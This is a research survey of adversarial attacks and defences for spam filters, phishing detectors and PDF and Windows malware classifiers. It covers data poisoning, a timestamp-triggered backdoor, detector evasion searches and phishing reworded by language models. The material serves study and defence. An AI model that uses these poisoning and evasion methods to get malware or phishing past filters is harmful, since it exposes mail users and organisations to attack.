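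Good-word lists built by testing the filters cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters, adding 5,000 newly labelled messages to the training data and giving them extra weight. The spam among these messages was disguised in the same way. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the spam was disguised. As in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the words that spammers overused no longer counted as signs of legitimate mail.

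Retraining worked without any description of the spammer's aims, so the result is good evidence for simple retraining. But the experiment tested the retrained filters against the same word lists as before and did not let the simulated spammer look for new ones. Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

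### Was poisoning practical?

Retraining a filter on padded spam can make it flag more legitimate mail, because the added words also occur there. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) measured this effect on the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had also used. The experiment added 100 words, drawn from the 1,000 most common in English, to the body of every spam message in both the training and the test mail. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. This implies that the filter wrongly flagged roughly 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages, up from about 87. In a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94% to 84%.

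The attack did not help the spam get through. Both filters had caught 99.6% of the spam before the poisoning and caught all of it afterwards, because the common words had become signs of spam. Stern and colleagues therefore compared the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each does better by defecting. If all the big spammers padded their messages, users might stop trusting their filters. But any one spammer could get more mail delivered by leaving the padding out, which would also weaken the poisoning. Filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly. Stern and colleagues concluded that the attack was not an immediate danger, although the developers of SpamAssassin described it in a talk (2004) as effective.

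Companies also disagreed about poisoning, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, warned that added words could defeat Bayesian ones, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that the words had little effect.

He also tested a new attack that diluted the filter's training data. In a typical naive Bayes filter, the weight of a spammy word depends on the fraction of known spam that contains it. If the filter learns from a flood of extra spam, each with a single meaningless word, that fraction falls for every real spam word. He used 10,075 of his own messages, of which 3,417 were spam, and let the filter train on its own classifications. Without the attack, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam. With 100 one-word messages for every real spam message, it caught about 97%. The attacker had to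 send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, or almost 3,400 for each one. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. An operator could stop the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's database or by not training on every message.

Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Some weaknesses came from a particular program's design. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an attack that exploited how POPFile counted every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes counted only the number of messages containing it.

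### Disabling SpamBayes with 1% of its training mail

The effort required looked very different when the attacker wanted to keep legitimate mail from its recipients. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published a series of such attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it received. They also assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and that the organisation always correctly labelled the attack messages as spam.

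SpamBayes starts with the same calculation as in Graham's "cash" example. For any word, the raw score is

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of the training spam that contains the word and h is the share of the training ham that does. The program then moves the score towards a preset value, by a lot for a word it has rarely seen and by very little for a common one. To judge a message, it takes up to 150 words with scores far from 0.5 and combines them into a number between 0 and 1. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less is ham, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything between is "unsure".

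Suppose the training mail consists of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 messages that each contain a huge list of words. A word that had occurred in 20 ham messages and 1 spam message now occurs in 102 spam messages out of 5,101. This raises s to 0.020, while h stays at 20 / 5,000 = 0.004, and the raw score becomes

0.020 / (0.020 + 0.004) = 0.83

| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it before attack | Score before | Score after |
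|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon, on the attacker's list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Common, on the attacker's list | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Uncommon, not on the list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The common word still counts in a message's favour because the filter had seen it in so much ham, but the uncommon word has become a sign of spam. Graham relied on uncommon words, such as the vocabulary of someone's job, to protect legitimate mail. An attacker has to find out which of these words a recipient uses in order to disguise spam with them, but can make the filter treat them as signs of spam without knowing this, by including nearly all of them at once.

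Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. Each attack message contained either all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of newsgroup posts, which included slang and common misspellings. The newsgroup version did more damage. When attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, enough that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

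When the attack messages made up 2% of the training mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original messages together. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. Mason had helped write the 2004 report on poisoning with common words, and had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

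A focused attack is harder to notice because it targets a single expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. In the paper's tests on 20 target messages, with an initial mailbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words and sent 300 attack messages changed its classification 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses are enough because a correctly guessed word becomes much more suspicious, while the other words become only very slightly less so.

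The main defence they tested rejects training messages that harm the filter. For each new message, the program trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the message if it makes the filter much worse. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those numbers caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. The test used only 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the attack.

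This defence could not tell focused-attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms one future message, and the 50 messages that the program checks may include nothing like it. To detect the harm, the organisation would need test mail resembling the target, and therefore some idea of whose messages an attacker wants to block. The program lacks this information, although an employee handling a competitive tender might have it.

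Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the thresholds after each training run. This stopped SpamBayes from labelling ham as spam during a dictionary attack, but the filter then labelled almost all real spam "unsure".

Lowd and Meek's filters recovered because they learned from the mail that spammers were sending, but Nelson and colleagues damaged SpamBayes by sending mail for it to learn from. Researchers have found the same problem in the training sets of malware detectors. If a filter stops learning, spammers can keep using every good word they know, so the practical choice is how carefully to select the training mail, which depends on the attacks the operator expects.

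### Kaspersky's attack on its own model

Most of these experiments used open-source programs or filters built for research, but the security company Kaspersky tested poisoning on a model from its own product. It described the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on its research site, Securelist. The model, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that examines technical headers and holds back suspicious messages while Kaspersky updates its other filters. It is trained on headers that Kaspersky's anti-spam system has labelled automatically, so an attacker can influence it by sending obvious spam with carefully chosen headers.

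The imagined attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to delay all mail from a rival company. Kaspersky's researchers added headers imitating the company's mail, labelled as spam, to the training and test data. The model became very likely to quarantine the company's real mail once the imitations exceeded about 5% of the data. With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which monitoring systems would probably detect. The researchers then gave the imitations a timestamp matching the day the new model would go into service. This created a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular marker is present. The backdoor needed only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages.

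Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or its recall (the share of spam it catches). One company's mail is a tiny part of the total, so a model can fail completely on that mail and still have high overall accuracy. The researchers therefore designed another check that compares the scores the old and new models give to legitimate mail. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. The check raises an alarm if this distance is larger than it usually is between clean versions of the model.

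The check detected the poisoning except when the timestamp was a year ahead, because no current mail carried that date and the poisoned model behaved normally in every test. Securelist also recommends searching the training data for possible backdoors, which requires people to think of markers an attacker might use. The company's engineers had an advantage over a real attacker because they knew the model's features and how it got its labels.

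### Spam reworded by language models

Many older disguises leave traces that a filter can use. In a sample of 386 phishing emails, *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found that messages with malformed HTML scored about 1.1 points higher on SpamAssassin, making them more likely to be caught. A language model can change most of the words in a message and still produce fluent text with no such traces. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham expected filters to force individual spammers to write more cleverly, and he hoped many would find this too much work. Language models weaken that hope by making rewording easy.

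Experimental results differ on how much rewording helps email evade filters. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite a study by Pajola and colleagues in which older kinds of classifier, trained on older public mail, lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on a collection written by language models. They also cite tests by Afane and colleagues in which rephrasing substantially reduced detection by several conventional filters, including Gmail's. By contrast, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail but reached an F-measure of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by language models.

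Part of the disagreement may come from changes in the legitimate mail. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of machine rewording. They trained detectors on phishing written by people, then tested them on human-written and machine-reworded versions of other phishing emails, with legitimate mail from the same source throughout. They kept every version of the test emails out of the training data. The table gives the share of phishing each detector caught when set to flag 1% of legitimate mail. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings.

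| Detector | Written by people | Reworded by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier using word frequencies | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Trained classifier using embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Similarity to known phishing, using word frequencies | 44.0% | 27.2% |
| Similarity to known phishing, using embeddings (CyberCane) | 87.6% | 87.7% |

Rewording seriously weakened only the detector that searched for known phishing emails with similar words. The trained classifiers performed as well as before, even the one that used only word frequencies. A reworded phishing email still has to make its request. Graham made a similar point about mortgage advertisements, which he thought could hardly avoid words like "lenders" and "refinance".

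New legitimate mail caused much more trouble. Hakim and colleagues set the trained detectors to flag 1% of legitimate messages in an older public collection, but the same detectors flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate mail in the 2025 collection. Pajola and colleagues' test collection also contained machine-written legitimate mail, so some of the lost accuracy there may have come from that mail rather than from better-disguised phishing. Changes in legitimate mail would not explain a drop in detection when only the phishing changes.

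The rewritten emails in Hakim and colleagues' test came from an existing collection, and nobody had adjusted them to defeat these detectors. A spammer with feedback from the detectors could keep asking for new versions until one passed. Evidence on deliberate manipulation is still limited. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have published accuracies above 99% on unaltered mail but have seldom compared older classifiers and language-model classifiers on the same manipulated emails. When Toth and colleagues had 3,300 emails reworded into 19,800 variants, the language model Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the new versions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two points.

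Padding phishing emails reduced CyberCane's detection rate more than rewording them did. Hakim and colleagues appended legitimate text to each phishing email, doubling its length. This made the embedding of the whole email more like that of ordinary mail, and the share of phishing caught fell from 78% to 25% in the worst of three settings. They then split each email into segments of about 500 characters and scored the email by its most suspicious segment. In the same setting, this version caught 77% of unpadded phishing and 64% of padded phishing. They always added the text after the original message, so they did not test how well segmenting works when an attacker mixes the two.

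## Experiments on PDF malware detectors

Malware, unlike spam, must still run after an attacker disguises it. Researchers have often studied this constraint using PDF files, partly because two detector designs and a large collection of malicious PDFs, the Contagio archive, were freely available. When someone opens a typical file from the archive in a vulnerable PDF reader, a hidden script exploits a flaw in the reader and downloads more malware.

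### Two ways to describe a PDF

A PDF consists mainly of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, which refer to one another. A reader program starts at a root object and follows these references, so the objects form a tree. In a simple malicious file, one branch below the root, called Pages, might lead to a blank page, and another, called OpenAction, might lead to a script that runs when the file opens. The script's position in the tree is its structural path, /Root/OpenAction/JS.

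The detector PDFrate searches the file's raw bytes for keywords instead of using the tree. It computes 202 features, including the number of pages, fonts and scripts, the file size and the length of the author's name. It passes these features to 1,000 decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions learned from partly random selections of the training data. The score is the share of decision trees that classify the file as malicious.

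SL2013 uses the object tree instead. Each of its 6,087 binary features indicates whether the file contains a particular structural path. A nonlinear support vector machine combines the features, so the effect of one path depends on which others are present. A later version, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings. Several papers use the name Hidost for both versions, which makes their results easy to confuse.

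Both designs were more than 99% accurate on unaltered files, and SL2013's developers also expected it to be hard to evade. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) recounts that the strongest imitation attack those developers could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack could add objects to a file but not remove any.

### What the attacker has to know

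In their 2014 paper *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested how much an attacker needs to know to evade PDFrate, which was then running as a public website. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, nearly all of which scored 100%. Their program could set 35 of PDFrate's features to any value and increase 33 others, together about a third of the total. It did this by adding text to a part of the file that PDFrate searched but PDF readers skipped, so the malicious script still worked.

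The experiments used two attacks, neither of which relied on feedback from the website. The mimicry attack copies the feature values of a harmless PDF as closely as possible. It repeats this for 30 harmless PDFs and keeps the version that a substitute classifier on the attacker's own computer scores as least malicious. The gradient attack repeatedly changes the features in the direction that lowers a substitute classifier's score fastest, while staying close to the values found in real harmless files.

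An attacker who knew only the features, and trained the substitute on separately collected files, reduced the median score to 42% with mimicry and 34% with the gradient attack. An attacker who also knew the training data and the learning algorithm reduced it to 28%. Most of the reduction therefore required only knowledge of the features, and even that knowledge was incomplete, because PDFrate's developers had described just 135 of the 202. Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who knew none of the features because they knew of no suitable method.

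Šrndić and Laskov's results also show why attacks on feature values can be misleading. In one case, the gradient attack called for a PDF with a negative file size and an author's name that had a length of zero but contained 11 characters. No PDF has those properties, so the program produced the nearest file it could. This approximation was often good enough, but another attack that worked well on feature values was ineffective when they applied it to real files.

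PDFrate's developers had proposed adversarial retraining, in which they altered some of the malicious training examples to resemble an expected attack. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but when they used mimicry instead, accuracy on the attack files fell below 10%. Retraining on mimicry restored accuracy, but they thought it unrealistic to expect defenders to predict the right attack.

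### Disguises found by trial and error

Xu and colleagues designed an attack, EvadeML, that needs no list of features. It uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program makes 48 copies of a malicious PDF and alters them at random by deleting objects, inserting objects from harmless PDFs or replacing one object with another. It runs each copy in a sandbox to check that the copy still contacts the same internet addresses as the original. It favours the working copies with the lowest detector scores and alters them again, for up to 20 generations. It also reuses successful sequences of changes on other files.

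Earlier researchers had mostly allowed attackers only to add material, since removing an object could easily break a file. EvadeML also breaks many files, but it uses a sandbox check to find and discard them, which made deletion practical.

Xu and colleagues reported evading PDFrate and SL2013 with all 500 of their test files, although a later correction reduced the figure for SL2013. On one desktop computer, the search took just under six days for PDFrate (an average of 16 minutes per file) and about two days for SL2013 (5 minutes per file). Running files in the sandbox took most of that time. The table shows how one file changed when the program inserted several pages from a harmless PDF.

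| Property | Original file | With pages inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1 | 68 |
| Fonts | 0 | 70 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 |
| Size in bytes | 36,028 | 503,739 |
| PDFrate score | 0.998 | 0.43 |

The fonts had the largest effect. Most malicious files in the training data contained no fonts, because their creators had not bothered to include any text. The classifier had learned a real difference between malicious and benign files, but an attacker could remove it with almost no effort. Even the number of JavaScript keywords was unreliable, because the targeted PDF reader would run a script without the keyword that PDFrate counted.

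For 388 of the 500 files, a version made to evade SL2013 also evaded PDFrate. For only two files did a version made to evade PDFrate also evade SL2013, because inserting pages changes PDFrate's counts a great deal but adds few new structural paths.

EvadeML depends on the attacker seeing an exact score for every attempt, and on the operator neither noticing the attempts nor retraining the detector. These conditions are realistic if the attacker has a copy of the detector, but less so for an online service. The attacker must also know roughly what kind of feature the detector uses, since changing the object tree would do little against a detector that examined only the text of scripts. Xu and colleagues took the 500 files from a collection of 10,980, keeping only those that visibly contacted the internet in their sandbox and that both detectors initially caught.

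Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores might make the attack infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed that it did not. Their program, EvadeHC, sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file, as an attacker would who emailed test attachments to their own account. It creates its own measure of progress by altering a file at random, one step at a time, and calculating

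gap = steps until the detector accepts the file − steps until the file stops doing harm

In one example, the detector accepted a file after about 60 steps on average, but the file stopped working after 42, a gap of 18. EvadeHC keeps the variants with the smallest gaps and continues from those. A negative gap means the detector has accepted a file that is still harmful.

EvadeHC also succeeded with all 500 files against both kinds of detector. Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and limited each attack to 2,500 queries. At the strictest settings, EvadeHC evaded PDFrate with 35% of the files and the structural detector with 62%. A version of EvadeML that had access to the detectors' scores, but could not reuse successful sequences of changes, succeeded with 26% and 50%. They think EvadeHC did better because it also measures how close a file is to losing its malicious behavior.

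Stricter thresholds and limits on queries therefore helped more than hiding scores, though the experiment did not measure how many more harmless files the stricter detectors would block. Dang and colleagues also suggested that a detector could store past submissions and look for groups of similar files, since most attacks needed hundreds of queries. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters also needed many queries.

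### Retraining on real files or on feature values

A defender who wants to retrain a detector against such attacks can generate real evasive PDFs or only lists of feature values. Lists are much easier to produce because nobody has to build or run a file, and most mathematical defences depend on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether retraining on such lists protects a detector from attacks that use real files.

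The experiments used four detectors: SL2013, a version of Hidost with 961 features, and two versions of PDFrate with the 135 published features. One version of PDFrate kept the original numbers, such as a page count of 68, and the other recorded only whether each number was zero. All four detectors used support vector machines, which the original PDFrate did not, so the PDFrate results are for close imitations of it.

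While repeating the EvadeML attack, Tong and colleagues found that an error in its code had caused Xu and colleagues to evaluate SL2013 on the wrong feature values. After they fixed the error, EvadeML evaded SL2013 with 84 of 100 test files rather than all of them. It evaded Hidost, the newer design, with 98.

For problem-space retraining, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the resulting PDFs to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked it again. They did this for about ten rounds. For feature-space retraining, they replaced EvadeML with a program that looks for the feature values x that minimise

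Q(x) = f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here f(x) is the detector's score and m is the original malicious file's list of features. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises changes. The simulated attack searches for a low score with few changes, but it cannot check whether the result corresponds to a working file.

The table shows the share of the 100 test files with which EvadeML failed to evade each detector. None of these files were among the 40 used for retraining. The last column is for feature-space retraining in which the simulated attacker is not allowed to change certain essential features.

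| Detector | No retraining | Real PDFs | Feature values | Feature values, essential ones fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, original numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |
| PDFrate, zero or not | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Retraining SL2013 on real PDFs produced by EvadeML worked very well against that attack and had almost no effect on accuracy with ordinary files. However, EvadeML kept finding new ways to evade SL2013 during the early rounds of retraining and only began to fail clearly after the sixth, so an operator who stopped after one or two rounds would have gained little.

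Feature-space retraining left SL2013 and Hidost much more vulnerable to evasion. It protected PDFrate completely but made it less accurate on ordinary files. All the detectors retrained this way caught fewer malicious files when set to produce very few false positives, as most operators would want.

Changing PDFrate's features to record only whether each number was zero helped more than either kind of retraining. It raised the detector's resistance from 2% to 100%, which surprised Tong and colleagues, and preserved its accuracy on ordinary files. The change probably worked because it removed much of the attacker's control. Going from 1 page to 68 greatly changes a page count, but does not affect a feature that records only whether the file has any pages.

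### Features the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues suspected that feature-space retraining failed on the structural detectors because the simulated attacker could make changes that would ruin a real attack, such as deleting the path to the malicious script. They therefore looked for each detector's conserved features, the ones the attack depends on.

To find these features, their program deletes each object from a malicious PDF in turn and runs the result in a sandbox. If the file still does harm, the object's path is not conserved. The program then replaces each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and runs the file again. This rules out paths where an object has to be present but almost any object will work.

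A path may be essential in one file and dispensable in another. To produce a single list, the program drops a path if the files that don't need it outnumber those that do by at least three to one. It also tracks dependencies, since deleting one object can remove others further along the same branch.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the zero-or-not version of PDFrate. Half of SL2013's eight lead to JavaScript. Others, such as the path to the pages, are also common in harmless files, so they are poor evidence of malice even though the attack depends on them. Standard statistical methods for choosing features therefore tend to miss them. When Tong and colleagues used such a method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three of the conserved features were among them. All eight were included only when the method chose 510 features.

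A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it was a poor malware detector. When it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of malicious ones. Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and adding one rule to the simulated attack:

xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved feature i

With this rule, feature-space retraining raised resistance to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files less than retraining without the rule did. If the simulated attacker can delete the malicious script, the resulting features may describe a harmless document, and training the detector to flag them encourages false positives.

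Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features that involve JavaScript, which a human expert might choose. This worked better for SL2013, where resistance rose to 100%, but much worse for Hidost, where it reached only 53%. It is unclear how sensitive the method is to small changes in the list of fixed features.

This approach automates more of the modelling than most adversarial retraining does, because the program automatically identifies which parts of a file an attacker needs. However, people still choose the malicious files and define harm. Xu and colleagues supplied the test files, which they had selected for their network activity. If attackers switched to PDFs that caused damage without using the internet, someone would have to update the sandbox to detect the new behaviour before the program could find the features that behaviour relies on.

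### When the attack changes

A detector that resists EvadeML, which can insert, delete and replace objects, does not necessarily resist simpler attacks. Tong and colleagues found that detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were often defenceless against several other attacks.

The clearest case was MalGAN, in which one neural network learns to disguise malware by adding features and another learns to imitate the detector. Most of the detectors that had withstood EvadeML caught none of the disguised malware, while those retrained with conserved features caught all of it. MalGAN produces lists of features rather than actual PDFs, but because it only adds features, an attacker could probably make the same changes to a real file by adding the matching objects.

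A stronger version of the mimicry attack, which copied the harmless PDFs that the detector scored as least malicious, also defeated much of the protection gained by retraining on EvadeML's results. Both kinds of feature-space retraining still protected against it. This is probably because EvadeML's search explores only a small part of what an attacker can do. It stops when it finds a variant that evades detection, and it takes its harmless objects from a handful of PDFs, so retraining on its results blocks those particular variants. A simulated attacker that can change almost any feature produces a wider range of examples.

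Tong and colleagues then designed an attack on the conserved features. PDF allows more than one way to write the name of an object, and PDFrate's keyword search matched only the usual one. They rewrote a few names, which hid the script from the search without affecting how the file ran. The table shows the share of these files that each version of PDFrate still detected.

| Version of PDFrate | Caught |
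|---|---|
| Zero-or-not, conserved features only | 0% |
| Original numbers, retrained on EvadeML's PDFs | 30% |
| Original numbers, retrained on feature values | 100% |
| Zero-or-not, retrained with conserved features fixed | 98% |

The attacker could not remove the script but could keep PDFrate from detecting it. Whether a feature is "conserved" therefore depends on how the detector reads files as well as on what the malware needs. The last detector still worked because it had also learned to use many other features, although Tong and colleagues did not fully explain why these were enough.

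Protection was weaker against reverse mimicry, which adds a malicious script to a harmless PDF. This attack defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. It also evaded the structural detectors in a substantial share of cases, even when they used conserved features, because it put the script at paths too rare to be among those the detectors record. Retraining cannot fix this because it does not add new paths to the feature set. Tong and colleagues concluded that detectors of this type may be inherently difficult to protect.

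### Proving that some changes cannot work

All these defences were tested only against particular attacks, so a better attack might still succeed. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that no change in a certain class could get a file past the detector.

They defined the classes by branches of the object tree. Their data contained 42 possible branches directly below the root. An attacker who adds any number of pages changes only the Pages branch. That branch has 1,195 features and therefore 2¹¹⁹⁵ possible combinations of values, which is too many to test, but a program can calculate the worst case.

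Suppose a linear detector flags files that score above 4 and a malicious file scores 6. The attacker may add anything to a branch with four features, all currently absent, whose weights are −0.8, −0.5, −0.3 and +0.4. The best choice is to add the three with negative weights, which gives

6 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.4

The detector still flags the file, so this one calculation covers all 16 combinations. Chen and colleagues used a neural network, for which the exact worst case is much harder to find, so their program calculates upper and lower limits for each layer's output instead. These limits may be too wide, so the program sometimes fails to prove that a file is safe from evasion, but its proofs are never false.

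They included this calculation in the training, which minimises

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying a file x. The second is the penalty for the worst permitted alteration x′, which the program estimates from the limits. For each kind of change, the table gives the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which the program could prove that no such change would evade detection. The table includes a monotonic classifier, in which adding features can never make a file look less malicious.

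| Detector | False positives | Delete within one branch | Add within one branch | Add anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained on generated attacks | 0.15% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 8% | 99% | 99% |
| Trained for proofs, one branch | 0.56% | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Trained for proofs, one branch and anywhere | 1.89% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

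A zero means that the program proved nothing, so an attack could still fail. When Chen and colleagues ran a gradient attack that could add features within only one branch, the detector retrained on generated attacks still caught 85% of the files. A more capable attack might have lowered that figure, but no attack could lower the proven shares.

The detectors with proofs produced more false positives than the ordinary network, 8 times as many with the one-branch detector and 27 times as many with the broadest protection. Chen and colleagues limited the permitted changes partly for this reason. Xu and others had earlier retrained a PDF detector on evasive examples, which raised its false positive rate to as much as 85% because a sufficiently disguised malicious file has nearly the same features as a harmless one.

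Real attackers would not respect the limits, so Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored them. An improved version of EvadeML eventually evaded the one-branch detector with every test file, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. The same attack was ineffective against the monotonic detector and the one with the broadest protection. To evade these, it had to delete material, often including the malicious script.

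Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack to each defence. Against the monotonic detector, they moved the script to another place where it could still run, and every file evaded detection after at most ten feature changes. Against the detector with the broadest protection, they combined this move with changes spread over many branches. After three weeks, the detector still caught 44% of the files and the search had stopped making progress. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a limitation of the search, which would need improvement to evade the detector completely.

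Reverse mimicry was again a problem because the proofs covered changes to malicious files, while this attack starts with a harmless one. Of 250 such files, the one-branch detector caught none, the monotonic detector caught 49%, and the detector with the broadest protection caught 51%. Chen and colleagues planned to add proofs for changes to harmless PDFs, which would cover this attack. The program could prove resistance to every change within a class, but the researchers had to decide which classes an attacker might use.

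## Experiments on Windows malware detectors

PDF files suited early experiments, but researchers have studied Windows programs far more, as Košťál and Jureček (2026) note in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. A Windows program is a file in the Portable Executable format. It starts with headers that specify how Windows should load the program, followed by sections that hold code, data and resources such as icons. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from shared libraries, and some files include a digital signature identifying the publisher. Windows needs only part of this to run the program. Section names usually make no difference, and Windows does not execute extra bytes at the end of the file. The format also permits sections that the program never uses, as Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges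 for Windows Malware Classification*. Code is harder to alter, because changing one byte without adjusting others is likely to break the program. But an attacker can write the same calculation in many ways, and so change the bytes of the code while preserving what it does.

Most experiments attack either MalConv or the classifier released with the EMBER dataset. MalConv is a neural network that takes up to 2 megabytes of a file's raw bytes as input, so nobody has to choose its features. EMBER is a public dataset that the security company Endgame released in 2018 with a standard list of features and a trained classifier. Its second version describes each file with 2,381 numbers, based on properties such as its size, header values, imported functions, section names, text strings and how often each byte value occurs. The classifier consists of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors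 of the ones before it. According to its developers, the original EMBER classifier detected about 93% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports that MalConv detected 96% at the same false positive rate, although on different files.

### Attacks on bytes, features and code

MalConv gives weight to bytes whether or not they run, so an attacker can lower its score by adding bytes that do nothing. Kreuk and colleagues designed such an attack, using white-box access to choose the bytes. A defender can counter it by blanking out everything except the code before classification, but the attacker may be able to disguise which bytes are code.

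Rewriting the code exposes a different weakness: the network has learned patterns of bytes, not what the instructions do. One version replaces instructions with equivalent ones in the same place. Another moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, chosen to lower the score. Lucas and colleagues tried all these attacks on 100 malicious programs that MalConv had detected with high confidence. The table shows the share that then evaded detection, for each limit on how much the attacker could enlarge the file.

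| Attack on MalConv | 1% larger | 3% larger | 5% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append chosen bytes | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Move code and fill the gaps | 78% | 94% | 99% |

Replacing instructions in place, which adds nothing to the file, succeeded 26% of the time. It was also slow, averaging 74 minutes per file in earlier experiments. An attacker who moves code has more freedom, because almost any harmless instructions can fill the gaps.

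Decision trees like EMBER's have no gradient to follow, so attackers have to find weaknesses by trial and error. In 2021 Demetrio and colleagues used a genetic search, like the one Xu and colleagues had used on PDFs, to choose combinations of sections from harmless programs to add to malware. This works because many EMBER features describe the file as a whole. Adding enough harmless content changes the byte frequencies, the average string length and the number of sections, even though the malicious code is still there. In a later comparison, the attack evaded EMBER with 74% of files. However, in one of the two collections that Košťál and Jureček built, it increased the average file size by more than 1,000%.

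In reinforcement learning, a program changes files, receives a reward when one evades detection, and gradually learns which changes to try first on later files. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues evaded their target with 10% to 24% of files, only about two percentage points better than choosing the same changes at random. By 2024 the strongest program of this type evaded EMBER with 98.67% of files.

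These programs seem to learn mostly the quirks of one classifier. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues trained one against EMBER. It evaded EMBER with 54% of files but MalConv with only 11%. Against commercial antivirus products it averaged 2%, compared with 12% for random changes. An attacker who practises on a public classifier may therefore gain little against a different one.

It is also uncertain how many of the altered programs still work. Xu and colleagues ran every altered PDF in a sandbox, but research on Windows programs often relies on the changes being harmless in principle. Lucas and colleagues assumed that their changes preserved a program's behaviour, and while speeding up older attack code they fixed an error that could have broken some files. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether their altered programs still worked and acknowledged that faulty files were possible. Another attack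 used seven kinds of change designed to be safe, but its developers found that five of them occasionally produced invalid files. Published evasion rates may therefore be too high where nobody ran the altered programs.

### Retraining on evasive programs

Researchers were slow to apply adversarial retraining to classifiers of raw bytes because realistic examples took so long to make. Lucas and colleagues calculated that one pass through their training data would take about 31 years with the original method of replacing instructions. They cut this to between one and ten days by stopping each attack after a few rounds, improving the code and running more than 140 attacks at once.

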